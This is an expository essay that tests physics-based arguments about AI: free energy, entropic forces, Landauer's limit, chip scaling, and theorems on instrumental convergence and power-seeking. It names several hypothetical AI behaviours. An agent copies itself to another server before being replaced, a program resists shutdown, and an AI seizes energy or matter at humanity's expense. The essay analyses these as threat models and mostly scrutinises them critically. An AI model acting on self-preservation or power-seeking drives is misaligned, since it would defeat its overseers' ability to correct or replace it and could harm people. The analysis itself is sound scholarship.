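"Anything that persists minimises free energy" does not imply that any lasting AI will try to preserve itself, because "persists" in the mathematics only means having stable probabilities. An office assistant program that regularly shuts down when asked fits the principle, since being off is one of its usual states, and a program that regularly refuses to shut down fits it equally well.

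The principle is no better at predicting that AI will spread, because its derivation requires both the system and its surroundings to be at steady state, and a rapidly growing industry isn't at steady state.

Millidge and colleagues call the conditions "quite strict". The system's next move must depend only on its present state, random noise must simply add to its motion, and each blanket state must correspond to a different most likely internal state. Real organisms break some of these conditions, since they age and die, and X-rays reach the brain without passing through the senses. The conditions may still hold approximately for a while, but someone would have to check this for each system.

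Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the simplest suitable case, linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly. They found that letting the inside and outside interact only through a boundary does not guarantee a Markov blanket, because indirect effects travel around the loop between them and correlate the two. A boundary with two layers is one of the exceptions. The derivation also requires that no circulating flow links one part to another. In these systems, that holds only if the parts influence each other equally in both directions, which leaves "a very narrow space of parameters".

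The two greenhouses fall within that space because they are identical. If we replaced the neighbour with the night air, the pair would fall outside it, because the air chills the glass but barely warms up in return. An AI agent that reads thousands of documents and edits one of them is also unlikely to have a symmetrical relationship with its surroundings.

Aguilera and colleagues also dispute the inference from free energy to behaviour in the versions of the theory then available. Those versions rely on the average direction of movement for a given blanket state, an average that ignores how the system got there. In one example with two variables, the system spirals towards a resting point while the average direction points away from it.

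The principle, then, either covers few systems or fits almost any behaviour, depending on how strictly it is read. Its defenders reasonably answer that an unfalsifiable principle can still help people build falsifiable models. To apply it, a researcher has to write down a generative model, which gives the probabilities of outside causes together with their effects on the system. Friston and colleagues say that committing to one such model amounts to committing to a falsifiable theory. In the greenhouse example, measurements from two thermometers could disprove the claim that the air responds half as strongly to the pane.

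Researchers could do the same for an AI agent by specifying its preferences and predicting its choices. But in these models, called active inference models, researchers typically choose the preferences and enter them as the steady state that the agent should reach. A successful prediction would support that choice of preferences, but no result would refute the general principle. Millidge and colleagues accept that such models have been influential in neuroscience but say that the models neither depend on the principle nor provide evidence for it. The same caution applies to later arguments that use the principle, including those about mortal computation, in which a program is lost when its hardware fails.

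### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back partly because its molecules have more ways to be crumpled than straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that counts possible futures instead of present arrangements:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), where S_c = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X).

The sum (strictly an integral) runs over every path the system could take from its present state X during the next τ seconds. S_c is the entropy of those paths, ∇ gives the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force. The force drives the system towards states from which many different futures are possible.

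In Wissner-Gross and Freer's best-known simulation, a pole hangs from a cart that can slide sideways. They applied the force only to the cart, and the cart's motion swung the pole up and balanced it. Their informal explanation is that an upright pole can fall to any other angle using little energy. This worked when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and τ was longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle. In another simulation, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing a third. In another, two discs pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that they may have found a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

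Journalists soon applied the idea to AI. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* used it to explain how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise. According to Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, the idea reverses the usual science-fiction plot, because the impulse to control the future comes first and intelligence follows from it.

Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reported that the two researchers had "proposed the existence of a force", but their evidence consists of simulations to which they added that force themselves. In reality, a pole hanging from a cart stays down. The simulations could show that keeping options open is a useful rule for controlling a cart, but not that nature or an AI follows that rule.

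Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the formula doesn't even explain the pole. In a simulation that advances in small time steps, path entropy is the sum of the entropies added at each step. With the kind of noise used here, each step's contribution depends only on the size of the random kicks. If the kicks are equally large everywhere, a hanging pole and an upright one have the same path entropy, so path entropy has no slope and produces no force. Similarly, ten rolls of a die have the same number of possible sequences whichever square of a board game one starts from.

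In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite, so one has to measure it relative to some reference motion. Kappen shows that this relative entropy could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify the reference motion. Kappen says the disc puzzles might work for another reason, if the calculation leaves some of the moving parts unobserved, but this would not explain the pole balancing.

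Even if the formula were repaired, it would be unclear whether the proposal is a law or a definition. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might imagine possible futures and act to keep them diverse. As a law about intelligent agents, this is testable and has apparent exceptions, such as a chess player who delivers checkmate and so leaves no further moves. One could reply that winners have more options later in life, but if we can choose the time horizon and the relevant options after seeing a move, we can explain any move. If we instead define intelligent behaviour as behaviour that preserves options, no chess player can be a counterexample, but we learn nothing about what chess players will do.

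### Intelligence and value in thermodynamic terms

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) explicitly proposes defining intelligence as the degree to which a system makes rare but valid futures more likely. If such futures would have probability δ without the system and P with it, the system scores (P − δ)/δ. For example, if the chance of a ripe tomato in January is 0.1% in an untended greenhouse and 90% with a gardener, the gardener scores 899.

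To calculate this, someone must choose what counts as leaving things alone and which futures are valid. Chattopadhyay says validity depends on the field and could mean physical possibility, biological viability or the coherence of a text. A burglar and a locksmith who open the same locks could get the same score. Once people have made these choices, the measure may help compare abilities, but it doesn't indicate which rare futures a capable system will pursue.

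Chattopadhyay also proves that, under stated assumptions, a high score requires an accurate internal simulation of the rare futures. One assumption, that the system can't raise the probability of rare valid futures its simulation has missed, already contains much of the conclusion.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. An agent that keeps reinvesting its resource grows at the rate

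G = D(q ‖ r) − D(q ‖ p),

where q is now the true probabilities, p the agent's beliefs and r the prevailing expectation. Qian calls the last term dissipation, though it measures error in beliefs and not heat. Suppose frost comes on 80% of nights, but a bookmaker offers even odds. An agent that believes 80% and divides its whole budget accordingly grows by about 21% on a typical night. An agent that is 99% sure of frost shrinks by about 21%.

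Qian names this the "Second Law of Value" and says where the comparison with thermodynamics stops. Dissipation can't be negative in either case. But value depends on the chosen goal and the reference r, so Qian describes the law as a "structural analogy" that does not follow from statistical mechanics. (The similarly named "Second Law of Intelligence" is a counting argument about goals, which comes later.)

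Qian also separates definitions from findings in the experiments. When a model is calibrated and scored on the same answers, its growth by definition equals the information in its answers. Qian therefore scored ten small language models on fresh questions in three subjects, and growth still followed information closely, with a slope of 0.935. Another formula, for how far a group of agents drifts from its intended goal, did not apply to the capable models tested because their goals did not vary. Qian withdrew it as an empirical law.

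None of this lets us predict what an AI will want. In Qian's account, interacting with the world corrects false beliefs but provides no standard for what goals to have. This is a version of the is-ought gap.

### What would the principle forbid?

One way to test such a principle is to ask what observation of an AI system would contradict it. Suppose an AI agent's operators tell it that they will replace it at midnight. It could copy itself to another server or write careful notes for its successor.

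The free energy principle allows both copying and writing the notes. Chattopadhyay's measure could score either choice once somebody had decided which outcomes were valid. Qian's equation limits how fast the agent can gain from what it knows, but it doesn't favour either choice. If causal entropic forces are treated as a law, they might forbid writing the notes when copying would leave more futures open, but only if someone had fixed the time horizon and the list of possible paths before midnight. If they are treated as a definition of intelligence, the agent would merely count as less intelligent for writing the notes.

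Anyone who predicts that the agent will copy itself therefore needs another premise, perhaps about its training or goals, and researchers can test that premise on actual agents.

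## Calculations of physical limits on computing and growth

The free energy principle fits almost any behaviour, but other parts of physics rule some things out. A computer can't keep erasing information without giving off heat, and a planet that takes in more heat than it radiates gets warmer. Some people have concluded from such limits that superintelligence is impossible, and others that advanced civilisations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool.

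### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit of computer memory holds either 0 or 1. Suppose we don't know which, and we reset it to 0 whatever it held. Before the reset, two arrangements fit our description of the memory. Afterwards only one does, so by Boltzmann's formula the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, and at temperature T this takes an amount of heat

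Q = kT ln 2.

Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Chips use far more energy per operation than the minimum needed to erase a bit. Suppose a chip with 16 billion transistors draws 3.6 watts and runs at a billion cycles a second. If half the transistors switched every cycle, each switch would use 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 160 times the minimum. Most transistors don't switch in any given cycle, and if only one in fifty did, each switch would use nearly 4,000 times the minimum. Larger operations use much more. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, draws up to 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations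 a second. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase some 240 million bits at the minimum energy.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. If the brain's synapses (the connections between its cells) pass on 10¹⁴ signals a second, each signal uses about 70 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. But any claim about how many bits a synapse must erase to do its job, or how many erasures a thought takes, is a bridging premise, because it doesn't follow from Landauer's principle.

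The minimum also applies only to operations that lose information. If we add 3 and 5 and keep only the 8, we can no longer tell which numbers we added. If we also keep the 3, we can work out the 5. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that a computer can do any calculation in this reversible way. It stores its intermediate results, writes out the answer and then retraces its steps until it is back where it started. In principle, these steps need not produce any heat. The minimum still applies when the computer clears memory for reuse or corrects errors.

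Real machines would also lose energy to something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) note in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a reversible computer loses less energy this way per operation when it runs more slowly.

Refrigerating a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin. But an ideal refrigerator that pumps this heat into a room at 300 kelvin uses enough energy to make the heat reaching the room a hundred times larger, which cancels the saving. Running the computer colder saves energy only if its surroundings are already cold.

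### Waste heat on a growing planet

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a sphere radiates:

P = 4πR²σT⁴,

where R is its radius and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting P to the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs gives T ≈ 254 kelvin, which is the planet's effective temperature. The ground is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat.

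Raising Earth's effective temperature from 254 to 255 kelvin takes (255/254)⁴ times as much power, an increase of 1.6%, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts. By one projection, the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 1.14 × 10¹¹ watts. Their consumption would have to grow about 17,000-fold, or double 14 times, to warm the planet by 1 kelvin. That would take 70 years if it doubled every five years, or 14 years if it doubled every year. Another six doublings would raise the effective temperature by about 50 kelvin, which hardly anyone could survive.

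This simplified calculation ignores changes in ice, clouds and water vapour, and counts only heat that is new to the planet. A fusion plant adds new heat, whereas a solar panel in a field mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway.

Computing on Earth can't grow forever without making the planet too hot for people, but that doesn't show that an AI would let it grow that far. Someone who predicts that an AI would keep building power plants until heat stopped it also has to argue that the AI would want that much energy and would rather overheat the Earth than put its machines in space.

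Because of the Stefan-Boltzmann law, an AI can have a reason to stay well below the heat limit. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation in very cold surroundings, warmed mainly by its own activity. Its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses, and each erasure takes more energy as it warms. If it cuts its power by a factor of 10,000, its absolute temperature falls by a factor of ten. Its fuel then lasts 10,000 times as long and is enough for ten times as many erasures. An AI that wanted the most computing from its fuel would therefore run cool, though it would run hot if it had a deadline.

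### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Some researchers use physical limits to argue that superintelligence will never arrive. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Neil Lawrence (2025) imagines carmakers in 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and suspects that today's investment in superintelligence is the modern equivalent.

Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, takes inspiration from Maxwell's demon, an imagined tiny creature that could sit at a hatch in a greenhouse and let only fast air molecules in and only slow ones out. The demon would seem to warm the greenhouse without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. One resolution is that the demon must record what it sees and eventually erase the records, which takes energy according to Landauer's principle. Lawrence hopes to find a similar link between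 entropy and intelligent decisions. His first attempt is the "inaccessible game", a mathematical model of a system that is sealed off from observers and maximises entropy under constraints. Lawrence derives an equivalent of Landauer's principle from the model, but expects that the paper contains "clumsy mathematical errors" and calls the work "clearly still a long way from its destination".

A footnote narrows the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", the idea of AI improving itself in a runaway process. This version is easier to defend because a machine with a fixed power supply can't improve without limit. But a perpetual-motion machine is impossible because it would do work without any supply of free energy, and a data centre has such a supply. For the comparison to count against superintelligence, Lawrence would need to show that the limit lies close to human ability, which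 Landauer's principle alone doesn't show.

### How efficient is the brain?

The programmer Jacob Cannell has tried to estimate the physical limits on computing by studying the brain. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that a system slightly smarter than people could redesign itself and quickly become vastly more capable. Yudkowsky thought improvement on this scale was possible partly because the brain seemed to use about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires.

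Cannell replies that this compares the brain with the wrong minimum. A synapse's work is closer to multiplying two numbers than to flipping a switch, and multiplication takes far more energy. The brain also uses much of its energy to send signals between places. Allowing for both, Cannell thinks the brain is about as efficient as a conventional, irreversible computer can be. If so, a self-improving AI would find few ways to make its hardware much more efficient.

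One calculation from the debate assumes that ten graphics chips drawing 10 kilowatts can match one brain, and that an AI needs the computing power of ten billion brains to defeat humanity. The AI would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, around five times the world's current energy use. If it could make its hardware a million times more efficient, it would need only 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

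Even 100 terawatts of heat would raise the Earth's effective temperature by only about a twentieth of a kelvin, so the obstacle is building the chips and power stations. The figure of ten billion brains is also an assumption, and a much smaller number of fast, expert minds working together might be enough.

Critics answered that efficiency matters less than Cannell suggests, because an AI could fill a factory and use far more than the brain's 20 watts. Nuclear bombs, for example, are dangerous even though they release far less energy per kilogram than antimatter would. A reply to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses the brain as evidence against that paper's argument. A brilliant person's brain needs at most about 3 megawatt-hours to develop, roughly 20 watts for 17 years, so physics clearly allows a very capable mind to learn on that much energy.

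Cannell accepts much of this. He estimates that the sunlight falling on the Sahara could power trillions of brain-sized AIs that think a thousand times faster than people. He also takes the risk of human extinction seriously, but thinks AI would be more likely to outcompete people gradually than to attack without warning. Cannell's claims about the brain, if correct, weaken the case for a sudden leap in AI ability but don't limit what AI can eventually do.

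### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Cannell also thought that chipmakers were running out of ways to shrink their circuits. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), by Tim Dettmers, bases its argument mainly on the end of hardware progress. Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on less memory, starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them, and Dettmers says that the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with the movement, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area.

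According to Dettmers, graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from one-time improvements, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Dettmers expected improvements in how chips are connected in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. Dettmers also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply that growth, and without them Dettmers expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

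Only part of Dettmers's argument is physics. The time and energy needed to move data are a real constraint, but the claim about exponential resources is an empirical generalisation. Another part rests on a definition: Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and then argues that robots will have limited economic value. Dettmers also says that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. That limit comes from the capacity of the human gut, so it doesn't apply to a data centre. As a doctoral student, Dettmers had argued that silicon packed as densely as the brain would overheat, which limits how small a computer can be rather than how capable it can be.

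Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary of his case in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and systems answering users' requests often use less than 10%. Full use would make training at most five times as fast. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that these made training a large model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers did, and tripled the peak speed at which chips could run models. If both training gains could be achieved in full, training would be nearly ten times as fast.

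A tenfold gain is large but finite, and Dettmers had already counted 4-bit arithmetic as the last of the one-off features. Fu's other point, which is harder for Dettmers to answer, is that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so their performance didn't indicate what the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips each, would produce.

Evidence from the year since then favours Fu. Models kept improving quickly throughout 2026, although Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. But the construction only shows what companies expect, and scaling could still stall by the end of 2027, the later of Dettmers's two deadlines.

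If AI progress stalls, the cause will probably be money or engineering. Sixty gigawatts is about one thirty-thousandth of the heat needed to raise the Earth's effective temperature by 1 kelvin. Suppose Dettmers is right that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and each doubling of power yields one equal step. Even if chips never improved again, AI could advance about 15 more steps before its power use reached that level.

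By January 2026, Fu and Dettmers agreed on much about current AI. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents were already useful for writing the programs that control graphics chips, which are among the hardest to write, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind. Better chip programs matter to their disagreement because they are one way to use the idle capacity that Fu describes. Dettmers expects superintelligence to fill gaps of this kind without extending the frontier, but filling a tenfold gap could still change what AI can do.

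### Waiting for a colder universe

In an ambitious use of Landauer's principle, Sandberg and colleagues try to explain why we see no sign of advanced civilisations elsewhere. They suggest that civilisations far older than ours, if they exist, are aestivating, as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Its background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and will keep cooling as space expands. In some 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the faint radiation associated with the cosmic horizon, which is at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today. Converting the Earth's mass into energy at that point would power more computing than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now. A civilisation that wanted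 as much computing as possible should therefore collect its materials early and stay dormant until the universe has cooled.

This would explain why we see no alien civilisations only if some arose long before ours and spread over large regions. They must also be able to coordinate, defend their territory and sleep without leaving many visible traces, and at least some must choose to do so. Sandberg and colleagues expect the sleeping civilisations to leave machines on guard, which might stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes and using up the resources.

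The hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers can check. Sleepers should try to prevent processes that permanently waste matter, such as gas escaping from galaxies. A civilisation saving every form of mass and energy would even steer galaxies away from collisions, Sandberg and colleagues argue, and this would be conspicuous. Since astronomers see nothing like that, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby must have more modest aims.

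Bennett and colleagues found a mistake in how Sandberg and colleagues accounted for entropy. Landauer's formula uses the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this must be the background radiation, but a civilisation could put the entropy into anything that is not yet at equilibrium. Such things have negentropy, which is the difference between their entropy and the most they could have at the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any time, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

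For example, two insulated buckets might each hold a kilogram of water, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 280. An ideal engine running between them can power a device that erases bits and moves their entropy into the water, until both buckets reach 290 kelvin. The water's entropy has then risen by about 5 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 5 × 10²³ bits. The temperature outside the buckets doesn't affect this result, so waiting for the surroundings to cool would not allow more bits to be erased.

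Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion would hold for an unusual kind of fuel that can supply a lot of work but absorb almost no entropy. Bennett and colleagues say that Sandberg's group treated all of a reservoir's energy as available for work, which confuses energy with free energy. Our universe is full of hot stars, cold planets and other things that can still take in entropy. Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* compares using this negentropy now to taking money out of an account with no penalty for early withdrawal. Running computers slowly still saves energy, but Hanson points out that this is a reason to start early.

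Waiting for the universe to cool could let a civilisation compute more once its own matter had reached equilibrium. Suppose its matter is all at one temperature and the background radiation is a tenth as hot. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, waiting until the radiation is a hundredth as hot as the matter would allow about 14 times as many bit erasures. Even in this case, the civilisation could enclose some of the radiation in an insulated container and transfer its own entropy to it. Because it would control the container, it could later reverse the transfer without loss. It would need to wait only after taking control of all the matter within reach.

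Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude almost the opposite, that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that looks useless. They add that their model is crude and that the limited number of photons within reach might undermine both sides' reasoning about the distant future.

Landauer's principle holds whichever side is right. It rules out a civilisation that erases more bits than its negentropy allows, but a civilisation could sleep, expand at once or look after one small planet without exceeding that limit. The correction removes one reason for sleeping. It supports expansion only for a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible, or as much as possible of something else that uses up negentropy.

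## The argument that every goal requires energy

A civilisation can want more energy without valuing computing for its own sake, because almost anything else it might do also uses up free energy. Some writers turn this into a prediction about AI that doesn't require knowing what the AI wants:

1. Acting on the world uses up free energy.
2. More energy helps with almost any goal.
3. A capable agent will therefore try to get more energy.
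4. People hold much of the energy within its reach, or need it to live.
5. The agent will therefore come into conflict with people.

Only step 1 is physics. A robot that lifts a ten-litre watering can by a metre must do about 100 joules of work, whatever the water is for. It doesn't follow that the robot has any use for more energy than that. Step 2 is a claim about goals, and step 3 comes from decision theory, which studies how an agent with given goals and beliefs should choose. Step 4 is a boundary condition. Step 5 also assumes that sharing or trading would suit the agent less than fighting.

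The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in 2008. According to Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro started from microeconomics and argued that any efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives in. If a chess program's only goal is to win, staying on until the game ends serves that goal, because the program can't win once it is off.

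The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together they suggest that we could expect an AI to seek energy even if we knew nothing about its final goal. Researchers have since tested whether AI models resist shutdown, and the results vary between models, but the argument is meant to hold without such tests.

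Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

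### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced part of this informal reasoning with a proof. Its theorem is easiest to understand with a small example.

A greenhouse robot's battery is nearly flat. The robot can do nothing and run out of power permanently, or it can plug itself in, recharge, and then settle into either watering or sweeping indefinitely. A reward function assigns a number to each of these three final states, and we can assume that the robot is patient enough that only its final state matters.

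Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Going flat gets the highest reward in two of them, so plugging in is best in the other four. If charging gave the robot nine tasks to choose from, plugging in would be best in nine-tenths of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options that follow a first action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow a second, and the agent can reach these options only through those two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. In the greenhouse, "watering" can serve as the copy of "flat", and "sweeping" is the extra option.

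They also define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, going flat has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being at the charger has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

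The proof depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always finds the best course of action for its reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

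The environment must also have the right symmetry, so that one set of options contains a copy of the other. To get from "most reassignments" to "most robots", we have to assume that the reassignments are about equally likely. A manufacturer that wants robots to switch off on request doesn't choose among the six at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

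Even with all these assumptions, the theorem is about options, and energy matters only if it gives the agent more of them. One charge gives the greenhouse robot every option it can have, so it gains nothing from a second battery. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the flat state with ten standby states that differ only in the colour of a small light, and the robot can switch freely among them. There are now twelve final states, so if their rewards all differ, a standby state is best in five-sixths of the reassignments. The same reasoning that implied robots would avoid going flat now implies that most of them will go into standby. Thorstad's version uses a large network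 of harmless states called Dreamland. The objection that no sensible robot would care about the colour of its light relies on knowing something about what robots value, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Gallow and Tarsney on what follows

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tries to work out how much of instrumental convergence holds when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow draws the agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely. Unlike the greenhouse robot, this agent can also care about its own actions, so it might simply dislike using chargers. Gallow proves that in a single choice, random desires are as likely to favour one action over another as the reverse, so the agent is as likely to prefer leaving energy alone as taking more of it.

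Gallow also points out that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

Gallow does find some biases. An agent with random desires leans towards actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions it leans towards keeping its current desires. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim about keeping desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's agent also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a different prize is offered on each of ten days, and each day the agent can take that day's prize or wait for the next. There is only a one in ten chance that it wants the first prize most, so it will probably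 wait.

This last bias can lead an agent to risk death, even though it sounds like a drive to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with safety, while many begin with pulling the trigger. An agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger than to choose safety.

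In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the original claim. Tarsney treats an agent's options as lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney proves that if extra energy would let an agent improve on every lottery it has now, whatever its goal, then any agent that maximises expected utility will want the energy unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. This makes step 2 precise, but real choices rarely meet the condition, because getting energy usually closes off some options while opening others.

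When options involve trade-offs, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two machines. The first lets its owner rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets its owner raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest should take the first machine, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

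The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would find that attractive unless they had to give up a lot to get it or their prospects were already very good. So the argument is stronger for an AI that could realistically take over the world than for one with many strong rivals. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason to worry. But Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws, and accepts that they may predictably turn out to be harmless.

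Wanting power doesn't automatically lead to conflict either. If some friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, then each has absolute power over the toppings in Tarsney's sense. Tarsney thinks agents are more likely to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Even then, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, a country can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares a little about the people who live in them.

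### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people accept that AI would want a lot of energy but expect it to look elsewhere. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, has argued that most advanced AIs would move into space, since the Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d. The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of that light:

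πR²/(4πd²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the smallness of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would lose one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight it could collect. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. He could spend $77 on a cookie, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

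This is a good answer to the argument from size. Plentiful energy in space gives an AI a reason to go there, but not a reason to leave the Earth's share alone. It would have one if taking that share weren't worth the effort, for instance because people fought back, or if it cared about something on Earth.

The logic would be the same if sparing humanity meant giving up much less energy. Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person, would run every human body. That is roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI that placed no value on people would still have a use for the 800 gigawatts, while one that valued them modestly might give up all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

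Commenters on a repost, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, questioned the comparison with Arnault, who has given around $100 million to charity. One proposed a different analogy, in which Arnault takes over a small company and its founder asks to keep the $77 a year it used to earn. Humanity would likewise be asking to keep something it already has. Another cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an AI might care slightly about what happens to people. A third replied that caring a little may not be enough, because an AI willing to pay $1 for someone's survival wouldn't save them if air and food had become expensive.

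How much an AI would give up by sparing us also depends on what it does with the Sun. Jessica Taylor notes in *On Eating the Sun* that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that mass is useful for building computers. If an AI wanted to take the Sun apart, keeping it whole for our sake would leave nearly all the nearby matter unused, although lamps could light the Earth with far less matter.

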